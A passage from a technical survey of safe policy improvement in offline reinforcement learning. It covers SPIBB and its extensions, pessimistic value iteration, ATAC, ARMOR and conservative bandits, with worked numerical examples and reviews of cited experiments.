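which gives N∧ ≈ 33 million. If all 100 pairs of state and action were to reach that threshold, the logs would have to hold at least 3.3 billion decisions. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in the proof is unnecessary. Removing it would cut the requirement to about 8 million, but they have not proved that this is possible.

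Their experiments on a problem of this size used thresholds between 5 and 100. At N∧ = 20, the first term of the formula is 128 V_max, although no policy can fall short of another by more than 2 V_max. The threshold has to reach about 82,000 before that term falls to 2 V_max and can start to rule out the largest losses.

Later work has narrowed the gap but not closed it. Most of the 25.6 comes from the factor 2^|S|. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this factor by splitting each step with many possible next states into a chain of steps with two outcomes each. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives the resulting formulas, which reduce the requirement in the example to about 18 million samples, or about 13 million with an exact calculation for two-outcome steps. (These figures use ζ² in the threshold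 formula, where the 2025 paper prints ζ, apparently by mistake.) The saving is much larger with 1,000 states, where the logarithm falls from 705 to 22.

At the thresholds people use in practice, the theorem explains why the method should work but doesn't certify any particular policy. It shows that poor estimates for rare actions cannot affect the comparison with the baseline, and that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N∧. The evidence that N∧ = 10 or 20 is safe comes from experiments in which the researchers could measure each policy's true performance. Nadjahi and colleagues chose N∧ = 10 because it seemed the best compromise in such tests. A company with one batch of logs cannot choose its threshold that way, but it can run SPIBB on part of the batch and use the rest for a single accept-or-reject test of the resulting policy.

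### What happened in the experiments

Laroche and colleagues first used a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They generated 100,000 batches of each size, trained a policy on each batch with every method, and reported the average performance over all runs and over the worst 1%.

| Method | Average of all runs | Average of the worst 1% |
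|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained learning | above the baseline, far from optimal | poor, at times even with very large batches |
| Robust MDP | worse than unconstrained learning | too low to fit on the chart |
| High-confidence policy improvement | cautious with little data, slightly better than unconstrained with more | nearly safe |
| Penalty on rarely tried actions | joint best | below the baseline with small batches |
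| SPIBB | close behind the best | safe, except at low thresholds with ten trajectories |
| SPIBB variant that may drop rare actions | joint best | above the baseline throughout |

If the worst 1% of runs average more than the baseline, fewer than 1% of runs can have fallen below it. For this grid, that is stronger evidence than a guarantee at δ = 0.05 would be. Unconstrained learning failed because the baseline took some actions very rarely. Even large batches contained only one or two examples of these actions, and the learner relied on them without allowing for how few there were.

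The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. The robust MDP's policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal. But these policies always failed the standard method's safety test, so a company would have kept its baseline. High-confidence policy improvement ran at δ = 0.9, a confidence of only 10%, because that setting gave the best compromise between average and worst-case results. The penalty method worked well only after tuning. The theoretical penalty was about 100/√N, but the best setting was 0.003/√N.

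On randomly generated problems, the results depended on the quality of the baseline. With a poor baseline, unconstrained learning was better on average and safer, and SPIBB was too cautious on small batches. With a baseline 90% of the way from random to optimal performance, only the SPIBB methods counted as safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" still allowed some loss, since Laroche and colleagues describe a normalised score of −0.5 as still good, which in this test means a policy 85% of the way to optimal, compared with the baseline's 90%.

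In a simulated helicopter task, with a neural network and 300 runs per setting, unconstrained learning scored significantly worse on average than the baseline, and its worst tenth of runs had the lowest score possible. SPIBB improved the average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and the worst tenth once the threshold reached 8. The penalty method stayed far below the baseline. This test did not include robust MDPs or high-confidence policy improvement.

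The theorem assumes that the baseline collected the data. When Laroche and colleagues replaced the grid's logs with logs from a random policy, SPIBB still beat the other methods, but it was not completely safe when the threshold was 10 or less and the batch had 20 trajectories or fewer.

### Softening the threshold

A fixed threshold treats 19 examples as worthless and 20 as sufficient. Soft-SPIBB, from Nadjahi and colleagues, instead gives the policy an error budget ϵ in each state:

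Σₐ e(s, a) · | π(a | s) − π_B(a | s) | ≤ ϵ

The policy may change the probability of any action, but changes to rarely seen actions use more of the budget. In the example above, with 1/√N as the error and ϵ = 0.1, budget use is 0.21 per unit of probability moved from A to B and 0.43 per unit moved from A to C. C's estimated return is so high that the best use of the budget is still to raise C from 5% to about 29%. The simulator predicts a gain of 0.094 from this change. If C's true return is 0.10, the company instead loses 0.094, which SPIBB's fixed threshold would have prevented.

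In experiments, Soft-SPIBB found better policies than SPIBB and was safer at N∧ = 10, but its original bound was looser than SPIBB's and needed extra assumptions. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and Their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) found the safety guarantee faulty and proposed corrected versions. A company that chooses the original Soft-SPIBB for its experimental results should therefore not also cite its theorem as a safety guarantee.

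### When nobody wrote the baseline down

SPIBB has to copy the baseline's probabilities, and a hospital cannot list the probabilities with which its doctors choose treatments. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with the observed frequencies. In the example, C would get 9/200 = 0.045 instead of 0.05. Their theorem adds to the tolerated loss

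( 2 R_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( ( 3 |S| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′) ) / 2N )

where N is the number of trajectories, and it raises the allowed failure probability from δ to δ + 2δ′. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ′ = 0.01, about 64,000 trajectories reduce the extra loss to a tenth of R_max/(1 − γ), the most that any return could be. Compared with 33 million samples per pair, not knowing the baseline adds little to the data requirement.

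Two steps of the proof are informal. One treats the estimated baseline as a policy that could have produced the logs, although the analyst computed it from those same logs. The other assumes this dependence can only make the estimate more accurate.

The experimental evidence also conflicts. Simão and colleagues report that estimating the baseline reduced performance only slightly on random problems and one continuous task. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) report that SPIBB can do significantly worse without the true baseline policy.

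Sharma and colleagues' own method, decision-point reinforcement learning, does not need the baseline's probabilities during training. It departs from the baseline in a state only if some action there has at least N∧ examples and an estimated return no lower than the baseline's average in that state. In all other states it returns "defer", and the doctor decides as before. In the advertising example, the baseline averages about 0.55 over its 200 visits, so only B qualifies, and the new policy always shows B. The analyst doesn't need to know C's return, because the 200 visits give a good estimate of the baseline's average.

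The decision-point method can also use good actions that lead to rarely visited states. Suppose a treatment has 500 examples, but each patient then follows a different course, so every later state has only a few. A pessimistic method penalises each of those states and rejects the treatment. The decision-point method uses the total return up to the next state in which it would depart from the baseline, and it has 500 examples of that return.

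Sharma and colleagues built a test problem of this kind, and a second one in which eight of ten actions are disastrous. A pessimistic method did poorly on the first, and SPIBB did not consistently find a safe policy on the second. Both problems were designed to be hard for earlier methods, so the results show how those methods can fail but not how often they do. Sharma and colleagues' bounds depend on N∧ instead of the number of states and actions. Checking the finished policy before deployment still requires either the baseline's probabilities or a silent trial, in which the policy makes recommendations that nobody follows.

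### Hidden states and several objectives

Two other extensions change the problem. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) handles logs that show only part of the state, using policies with finite memory. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) adds constraints on expected costs. A hospital could use such constraints to require that a new policy improve recovery without increasing side effects, much as with the Seldonian tests.

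### Pooling data between states

SPIBB counts the examples of each state-action pair separately, even if the company knows that several pairs behave alike. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen's parametric version, from July 2025, uses that knowledge by having the analyst label each transition with a formula in unknown parameters, such as p for slipping and 1 − p for moving as intended. Pairs whose transitions carry the same set of labels then share their data for estimating the probabilities and for reaching the threshold. Suppose one slip probability governs all 100 pairs on a grid, and each pair has nine examples. With a threshold of N∧ = 200, ordinary SPIBB would copy the baseline everywhere, while the parametric version has 900 examples of the same slip and can change every action.

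They also remove actions that cannot be worth taking, before looking at any data. For each state, the algorithm computes the return the agent could secure if the worst possible next state always followed, and each action's return if the best possible next state always followed. If an action's best-case return is below the return the agent can secure there, no optimal policy takes it. In one of their examples, the agent can secure a return of 0, while another action leads only to states worth at most −191. This pruning requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. A more exact version that used a logic solver was impractical. One solver took six hours to establish that a single action on the grid could not be removed, and another had not finished after 12 hours.

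Engelen and colleagues tested five problems with 1,024 random seeds each. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Pruning reduced it by a factor of about 100 in a taxi problem and Pac-Man. Each technique helps only if the problem has the right structure. Pac-Man had no shared parameters, and pruning removed nothing in three of the five problems.

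In three problems, some seeds produced policies worse than the baseline, and pooling increased the losses because one wrong estimate affected many states at once. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that the parametric version always performs at least as well as ordinary SPIBB. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed these larger losses while preserving the reduction in data needed.

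Engelen and colleagues add that every loss was within the allowed ζ, but ζ was too large for this to be reassuring. In rock-paper-scissors, the player wins or loses one point per round, so no policy can score more than 40 points below another. At a threshold of 200, ζ was 41.36, so any loss was allowed. At a threshold of 1,000, ζ was 19.09, which would still allow a player who used to break even to lose almost every round.

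### Protection from unsafe states

Everything so far protects the company only relative to its baseline. If the baseline sometimes takes a patient into a dangerous state, SPIBB may copy that behaviour, particularly where data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, adds a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. The analyst supplies the logs, a set of unsafe states, a set of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. The method then has four steps:

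1. Put an interval around each estimated transition probability, so that all the true values lie inside their intervals with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each action, compute the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the safest possible choices afterwards.
3. Permit the action only if that probability exceeds 1 − θ.
4. Remove forbidden actions from the baseline, divide their probability equally among the permitted ones, and run SPIBB from this shielded baseline.

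The researchers ran 1,000 trials on each of four problems, with δ = 0.1 for the intervals and a baseline estimated from the data. Rewards were negative in unsafe states and zero or positive in all others, so negative performance means the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state.

| Problem | States | N∧ | θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 | 3 | 0.2 | average slightly below zero with little data, but better than without the shield |
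| Wet Chicken (a boat above a waterfall) | 26 | 7 | 0.2 | average above zero |
| Frozen Lake (a slippery grid with holes) | 64 | 3 | 0.2 | performance almost never negative |
| Pacman | about 118,000 | 3 | 0.01 | worst 1% of runs better than the unshielded average at every batch size |

The shield helped most with small batches and made little difference with large ones, but the formal guarantee is weakest when data are scarce. If each action in Frozen Lake has three possible next states, an action with three examples gets an interval wider than the range from 0 to 1, and a margin of 0.1 requires about 480 examples. When intervals are that wide, a state may have no action that meets the threshold. The algorithm then permits the action that comes closest, along with any that are nearly as good, and the theorem no longer applies. The gains on small batches probably come more from the map of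 possible transitions than from the estimated probabilities.

The shield also assesses each action without counting the risks already taken. With θ = 0.2, it could permit an action with a 19% chance of disaster, provided that a safe route remains if disaster is avoided. A policy that took such an action ten times would avoid disaster only about 12% of the time. The shield is designed this way, despite the limitation, to keep the computation manageable.

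The performance guarantee now refers to the shielded baseline, which nobody has run. SPIBB's proof requires logs from the policy it copies, so the theorem does not directly apply. The shielded baseline may also perform worse than the original, and on some problems its performance fell as the batch grew, because narrower intervals let the shield permit more actions. A hospital that wants both kinds of protection would still have to test the final policy against the one its doctors follow now.

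## Do the guarantees hold for large state spaces and neural networks?

SPIBB needs a log in which the same states appear many times. If 30 yes-or-no attributes describe each visitor and vary freely, there are about a billion possible states. In a log of a million visits, almost every state that appears would then appear only once, and SPIBB would copy the baseline nearly everywhere. *Deep SPI* points out that requiring a minimum count for every state and action does not scale even when the number of states is finite.

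In larger problems, the analyst has to learn about one state from similar ones. To do this, the analyst chooses a class of functions, such as all linear functions of the attributes or all neural networks of a given shape, and searches it for one that predicts returns well. The guarantees then depend on what the class contains as well as on the data.

### What the class must contain

Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the company takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. **Realisability** means that the function class contains Q^π. For example, the analyst might use linear functions to predict returns from the number of pages a visitor has viewed. If the expected return rises in a straight line with that number, the class of linear functions satisfies realisability. If it rises up to five pages and then falls, every linear function is wrong for some number of pages, and more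 data will not remove that error.

**Completeness** concerns the update that most algorithms use to find Q^π. The Bellman update turns a prediction f into

T^π f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ f(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and π chooses a′. Q^π is the one function that this update leaves unchanged. Completeness means that updating any function in the class gives another function in the class.

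A larger neural network makes realisability more plausible, but Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that adding a single function can break completeness. A class that contains only Q^π, for example, is complete. If the analyst adds the function that predicts zero everywhere, the class must also contain that function's update, the immediate reward r(s, a), to stay complete. It must then contain the expected reward over two steps, over three, and so on.

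Completeness helps an algorithm distinguish a wrong prediction from a random outcome. Suppose half the visitors in some state click, and f correctly predicts 0.5. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the squared error is still 0.25. To correct for this, algorithms commonly subtract the smallest squared error that any function in the class achieves on the same outcomes. This removes the right amount only if the class contains T^π f.

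The logged data must also cover the states and actions that any policy could reach. Let μ(s, a) be the share of logged decisions with state s and action a, and let ν(s, a) be the probability that some policy reaches that pair at some step. The **concentrability coefficient** C is the largest value of ν(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all policies, steps, states and actions. If one policy would make a particular offer to 20% of visitors, and that offer accounts for 0.1% of the logs, C is at least 200. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that efficient learning is impossible without some limit on C. Because C depends on every policy, a single offer that is rare in the logs can make it large, even if no sensible policy would make that offer.

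### Covering one policy instead of all of them

Pessimism weakens this requirement, as a one-step example shows. Suppose advertisement A has a true click rate of 6%, and the company can estimate its rate from the logs to within 0.5 percentage points. A's estimate is then at least 5.5%, and its lower bound is at least 5%. If the company picks the advertisement with the highest lower bound, and all the bounds hold, that advertisement's true rate is also at least 5%. Its rate is therefore at most one percentage point below A's, which is twice A's margin of error, however many badly covered alternatives there are.

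Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this argument to problems with H steps. Their pessimistic value iteration (PEVI) works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = r̂ₕ(s, a) + E[ V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) ] − Γₕ(s, a)

Here r̂ₕ is the estimated reward, the expectation uses the estimated transitions, and Γₕ is a penalty for uncertainty. The algorithm takes the action with the highest Q̂ₕ in each state, and V̂ₕ is the value of that action. If the penalties are at least as large as the estimation errors at every state, action and step, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

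ρ(π*) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2 Σₕ E[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], averaged over the trajectories of the optimal policy π*

The right-hand side of the bound depends only on the optimal policy's trajectories, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't weaken the guarantee. The same proof works with the baseline in place of π*, which gives a safety guarantee where ζ is twice the total penalty along the baseline's trajectories. A company can estimate that total if its baseline produced the logs.

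The difficulty is finding a valid penalty when counts are useless. Jin and colleagues give one for linear MDPs, in which the transition probabilities and mean rewards are linear in d known features φ(s, a):

Γ(s, a) = b · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the logged decisions at that step

If every state-action pair has its own feature, the square root equals 1/√(N + 1), where N is the pair's count. Otherwise, it behaves as if similar pairs added to each other's counts. Suppose the logs contain 900 decisions with features (1, 0) and 100 with (0, 1). A visitor with features (0.6, 0.8) gets the same penalty as a pair with its own feature and about 147 examples, even though no logged decision has her features.

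The multiplier is b = c · d · H · √ln(2dHK/δ) for K trajectories. The theorem does not specify the constant c. Suppose there are ten kinds of state-action pair, each with its own feature, and 20 steps with rewards of at most 1. If c were 1 and δ were 0.05, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 1 out of a possible 20 would take about two billion examples of each kind at each step. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their bound by more than factors of d and H, but those factors account for much of the two billion.

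Later work reduced the penalty for problems with finitely many states. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains that the simplest penalty is proportional to H/√N, and that a sharper one replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. If H is 20 and that standard deviation is 2, the main part of the penalty falls to a tenth of its original size.

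### Measuring the advantage over the logged policy

A penalty that is too small invalidates PEVI's guarantee, and one that is too large can make the learned policy perform worse than the baseline. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made safety depend much less on this setting. Their algorithm, ATAC, maximises the worst-case advantage over the behaviour policy μ, which they call relative pessimism. Petrik and colleagues' joint comparison with the baseline has the same form, but it takes the worst case over a set of simulators instead of a class of value functions.

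ATAC is a game between a policy π and a critic f, which is a function that predicts returns. It uses two averages over the logged states and actions:

L(π, f) = E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ]

D(π, f) = E[ ( f(s, a) − T^π f(s, a) )² ]

L is the advantage of π over the logged actions according to f. Here f(s, π) is the average of f over the actions π would take in state s. D measures how inconsistent f is with the logged rewards and transitions. For each policy π, the critic f^π is the function in the class that minimises L(π, f) + β · D(π, f). The learner then chooses the policy with the highest L(π, f^π). A small β allows the critic to be very pessimistic.

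Copying the behaviour policy μ scores zero for any f, because the logged actions are drawn from μ and so f(s, μ) and f(s, a) have the same average. The learner's best score is therefore at least zero.

A policy's score also never exceeds 1 − γ times its true advantage. The true function Q^π is one of the available critics, with D = 0 and L = (1 − γ)(ρ(π) − ρ(μ)). Since f^π minimises the sum of the two terms and D is never negative, L(π, f^π) cannot exceed this value of L. The chosen policy thus has a true advantage of at least zero for every β ≥ 0.

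In the earlier example, the old policy showed A and B equally often, with click rates of 6% and 2%. If the logs give these rates exactly, the game can be solved by hand for a single visit. The learner raises A's share by β percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%. At β = 0, it copies the old policy and gets a click rate of 4%. At β = 10, it shows A 60% of the time and gets 4.4%, and at β = 50 or more, it always shows A and gets 6%. A poor choice of β reduces the gain but never brings the click rate below 4%.

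With N logged transitions, sampling error adds a possible shortfall. With high probability it is at most a constant times

( V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √(k/N) + β V_max² k / ( (1 − γ) N )

plus an optimisation error, where k measures the complexity of the function and policy classes. Safety therefore holds over a wide range of β, as long as β grows more slowly than N. It does not require completeness. It does require that the function class contain Q^π for every policy the learner might consider, and that the policy class contain μ.

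Competing with the best policy that the data cover is harder because it requires completeness and a well-chosen β. The error also shrinks only as N^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as much data.

The theorem also doesn't quite apply to the practical version of the algorithm, which returns the last policy produced during training rather than a random mixture of all of them. Cheng and colleagues know of a provably efficient optimiser only for linear functions and a simple family of policies, not for neural networks.

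#### A reference policy that did not produce the logs

ATAC's guarantee is relative to the policy that generated the logs, which may not be the one now in use. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) allows any reference policy. Its method, ARMOR, keeps every model in a chosen class that fits the logs nearly as well as the best one. It then maximises the worst-case gain over the reference across these models, as Petrik and colleagues do with their uncertainty set. If the true model is among those kept and the policy class contains the reference, the resulting policy is at least as good as the reference, even if the logs contain no behaviour like the reference's.

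In the ARMOR paper's example, an agent starts in the middle of five cells. All the logged trajectories go left, to a reward of 0.1, while the reference policy goes right, to a reward of 1. Ordinary offline learning goes left because the data contain no other route. ARMOR must also consider models in which going right earns 1, and in those models any policy that goes left does worse than the reference. It therefore copies the reference where it has no data.

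ARMOR cannot always improve on the reference policy. If the reference is optimal in even one of the models ARMOR keeps, no policy beats it in that model, so the largest gain ARMOR can guarantee is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a neural version of ARMOR on 14 simulated robot datasets, using a near-expert reference policy that took actions outside the data. ARMOR was strictly better than the reference on five datasets and no worse on the other nine, though "no worse" meant only that the confidence intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard. They warn that the guarantee fails if training does not come close to the worst model. Finding that model exactly is NP-hard even in small robust MDPs, so a company cannot easily confirm that a neural network has found it.

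### Deep algorithms without a usable certificate

Several widely used algorithms adopt pessimism but give a company no number it could use as a guarantee:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a network to predict returns, and pushes its predictions down for actions the new policy favours relative to those in the logs.
- MOPO trains a neural simulator and subtracts a penalty for the simulator's uncertainty from each reward.
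- COMBO also trains a simulator, but applies a penalty like CQL's to simulated states instead of estimating the simulator's uncertainty.

*Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats MOPO as a form of PEVI whose penalty is the variance of the simulator's predicted next state. PEVI's theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the true error. For MOPO and COMBO, the required size depends on the distance between the simulated and true transition probabilities, which nobody can compute where the logs have no data. The simulator's variance can't replace that distance, because it may be small there even when the predictions are wrong.

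Cheng and colleagues note that CQL's theory covers only highly simplified problems with a table of states. Errors in such a table depend on how often each state appears in the data, and most states in a large problem appear once or never. They add that CQL lacks ATAC's robustness to β because CQL's policy and critic do not optimise one clear objective.

Cheng and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated control tasks where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table shows five of their 24 datasets.

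| Dataset | Policy behind the logs | ATAC | CQL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.2 | 85.6 | 86.6 | 94.9 |
| Walker, medium replay | 14.8 | 92.5 | 32.6 | 56.0 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 207.8 | 53.1 | 37.5 | – |
| Relocate, human demonstrations | 86.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | – |

ATAC did worse than the behaviour policy, which produced the logs, on 10 of the 24 datasets, and CQL did worse on 11. Eight of ATAC's failures were on data from human demonstrations or clones of them, where none of the algorithms improved on the behaviour policy at any setting. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the people's choices depended on more than the current state, so the policy class did not contain the behaviour policy. Hospital data would have the same problem if doctors acted on things they remembered but the records omitted,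 and the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

### Realisability and coverage are not enough

Completeness is easy to break, but without it, realisability and a small C are not enough for efficient learning. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* conjectured this, and Foster and colleagues proved it. They constructed problems with two actions, C at most 16, and a class of two candidate functions that contains Q^π for every policy. Any algorithm needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) samples to find a near-optimal policy in these problems, where S is the number of states. If each state is described by 100 yes-or-no attributes, S^(1/3) is about ten billion.

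The proof uses data that include states no policy can reach. These states create misleading patterns in the logs, and there are too many states for the learner to tell which ones matter. Real logs come from policies that somebody ran, so Foster and colleagues also proved that, for such logs, the number of samples must grow either with the number of states, or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ).

These results are consistent with ATAC's safety theorem, which also does not require completeness. A method can always be safe by copying the logged policy. Foster and colleagues rule out a general guarantee of finding a much better policy.

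Their proofs treat the logs as separate transitions, but complete trajectories carry more information. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that complete trajectories make efficient learning possible if C is bounded and every policy's value function is linear in known features. It also cites a result that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps when linearity is assumed only for the value function of the policy being evaluated. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that realisability and a bounded C are not enough to evaluate a policy, even when a single policy produced all the data.

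The guarantees also depend on the form of the reward. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) considers logs that record only whether all the steps in a trajectory succeeded, not which ones did. Suppose a treatment has 20 steps, each with two options, and works only if all 20 choices are right. If the logged choices were random, each option appears about half the time, so C is only 2. But only about one trajectory in a million contains the successful sequence, and the rest all record the same failure. If the hospital also recorded whether each step succeeded, a few dozen patients would probably be enough to identify the right choices.

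### Deep SPI and fresh data

*Deep SPI*, from October 2025, gives a safety theorem for learned neural simulators, but mainly for an online setting, where the agent gathers new data after each update. It replaces counts with the simulator's average error on data from the current policy. It also limits how far one update can move the policy, so that this average remains informative about the new policy.

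Let D be the largest factor by which the update raises any action's probability. If D < 1/γ, the true improvement is at least the improvement in the simulator minus

ζ = ℓ · ( e_R/γ + K e_P ) · ( 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

where ℓ is the average episode length, e_R and e_P are the average errors in rewards and transitions, and K measures how quickly values change between nearby simulated states.

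With γ = 0.99, each update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1%, for example from 0.50 to 0.505. Even with D = 1.005, perfect transitions, 100-step episodes and an average reward error of 0.001, ζ is about 30, while no return can exceed 100 if rewards are at most 1. The practical algorithm discourages large changes with a penalty adapted from PPO, a standard online method. In PPO, the penalty usually starts only after a change of 10% or 20%.

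The paper also describes how any method that learns its own description of the states can merge states that need different actions. For example, if two kinds of visitor respond identically to the current advertisement, the network may treat them as one. A new advertisement might please the first kind and drive away the second, but a policy that cannot distinguish them cannot show it only to the first. In a small maze built to test this, PPO merged two such states and earned about 4.8, while the Deep SPI algorithm kept them apart and earned about 8.

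On randomised versions of 57 Atari games, the algorithm outperformed both PPO and an earlier method with a similar simulator. A variant that trained its policy on simulated trajectories had a lower median score than either. This suggests that the learned simulators were more useful for shaping the network than for replacing real experience. An organisation with only a batch of logged data would need them for the latter.

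### Choosing settings without online trials

Cheng and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the simulator. A company with only logs cannot do this. Cheng and colleagues call choosing such settings from logs alone a difficult open question. Choosing the setting with the highest predicted return repeats the original mistake of trusting the most inflated estimate.

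The company can instead train one policy per setting and test them all on held-out data. With ten settings and a total δ of 0.05, each test gets 0.005, which increases the deduction in a normal-approximation bound by 57%. This works for short trajectories, but for long ones the importance weights become too variable, and estimating each policy's value with a fitted function again requires the assumptions about the function class.

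Relative pessimism makes the choice of β less risky, but trials are still needed. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at β = 0, where ATAC imitates the logs, and deploying policies with gradually higher values until performance drops. On the hopper tasks, ATAC beat the policy that produced the logs at almost every β and lost only at very large values. Other settings have no safe starting point. ATAC's fixed learning rate was too low for one half-cheetah dataset, and Bhardwaj and colleagues say that ARMOR's remaining settings still need tuning.

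## How can an algorithm keep exploring without falling far below the baseline?

Conservative exploration limits a company's losses in advance to a fraction α of the reward the baseline would have collected. Raising ATAC's β until performance drops does not limit how much the company loses before it notices the drop. Unlike Daedalus, a conservative algorithm can try an untested action, as long as the reward it has collected so far is enough to offset the possible loss.

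### Bandits and optimism

The theory began with multi-armed bandits, which are decision problems without states. In each round, the algorithm picks one of several actions, receives a random reward, and learns nothing about the actions it did not pick. A retailer choosing an advertisement for each page view faces this kind of problem if one view has no effect on the next. Regret is how much less reward the algorithm earns than it would by always picking the best action.

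The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) method adds a margin to each action's average reward so far and picks the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as data on that action accumulate. Suppose one advertisement has an observed click rate of 5% with a margin of 0.3 percentage points, and another has 4% with a margin of 2 percentage points. Their upper bounds are 5.3% and 6%, so the method shows the second. Showing it repeatedly either reveals a click rate near 6% or produces data that lower its upper bound.

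An optimistic algorithm finds the best action in the long run but tries many poor ones early on. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that wants to use such an algorithm but needs cash, so its revenue must never fall more than 10% below the current level.

### The exploration budget

Write μ₀ for the baseline's expected reward per round and μ(aₛ) for that of the action chosen in round s. Wu and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

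μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t, for every round t

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each baseline round adds αμ₀ to it, and a round with any other action adds that action's expected reward minus (1 − α)μ₀, a difference that may be negative.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.05 clicks per view and α = 0.1. Each baseline view adds 0.005 clicks to the budget, and each view that earns nothing uses 0.045. After 1,000 baseline views the budget is 5 clicks, which is enough for 111 views that earn nothing or 1,000 views of an advertisement with a 4% click rate. An advertisement with a click rate of 4.5% or more does not reduce the budget.

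A naive algorithm plays only the baseline until the budget covers UCB's worst possible losses, and then runs UCB. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 200 in the example.

### Conservative UCB

Their own algorithm saves and spends the budget as it goes. In each round it takes four steps:

1. Compute an upper and a lower bound on each action's expected reward.
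2. Propose the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the lower bounds of all the actions chosen so far and of the proposed one, counting each baseline round as μ₀, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀t.
4. If the result is at least zero, play the proposed action. Otherwise play the baseline.

An untested action has a lower bound of zero, so in the example the first nine views go to the baseline and the tenth to a new advertisement. Suppose there is only one alternative, and its true and observed click rates are both 6%. With δ = 0.05 and a standard margin for clicks, its lower bound stays at zero for about 3,900 showings, during which the algorithm shows it on one view in ten. As the bound rises, the algorithm revalues all the earlier showings, which lets it show the alternative more often. It shows the baseline for the last time after about 76,000 views, about 54,000 of which went to the baseline.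 The alternative was better from the start, so the caution was unnecessary and lost about 540 clicks.

With K alternatives and n rounds, the regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is UCB's ordinary regret. The second is the price of the constraint, which is now added instead of multiplied. It has this form because each click lost in exploration takes 1/(αμ₀) baseline rounds to cover, and each of the K alternatives needs its own trials. The price is much lower when the baseline is nearly optimal and most alternatives are clearly worse. The algorithm then rejects the alternatives quickly and loses little in its baseline rounds.

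No algorithm can avoid this extra regret entirely. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that meets the constraint, there is a set of expected rewards for which its regret is at least the larger of K/(51.5αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2. With 20 alternatives, μ₀ = 0.05, α = 0.01 and 250,000 rounds, the two terms are 777 and 312 (for rewards with a standard deviation of 1, much noisier than clicks). The bound holds even if the algorithm has to meet the constraint only in the last round. But under the theorem's conditions, the first term, which comes from the constraint, is larger than the second only when α is below about 0.08. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 10% tolerance has to add any regret.

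If μ₀ is unknown, the algorithm can estimate it along with the other rewards, and the regret bound keeps the same order. In simulations with a baseline worth 0.5, one alternative worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, not knowing μ₀ made a fairly small difference. With α = 0.1, the average regret eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB. If the rewards are chosen by an opponent rather than drawn at random, the regret that the constraint adds in Wu and colleagues' bound rises to order KL²/(αμ₀)². Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

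### Sharing information through features

Conservative UCB learns about each advertisement separately and ignores who the visitor is. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each combination of visitor and advertisement by a vector φ of d numerical features, and assumes that its expected reward is θ*·φ for some unknown vector θ*. Because θ* is the same for every combination, data on one advertisement help to predict the rewards of the others.

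Their algorithm, CLUCB, estimates θ* by regularised least squares. Around the estimate θ̂ it draws a confidence ellipsoid, the set of all θ with

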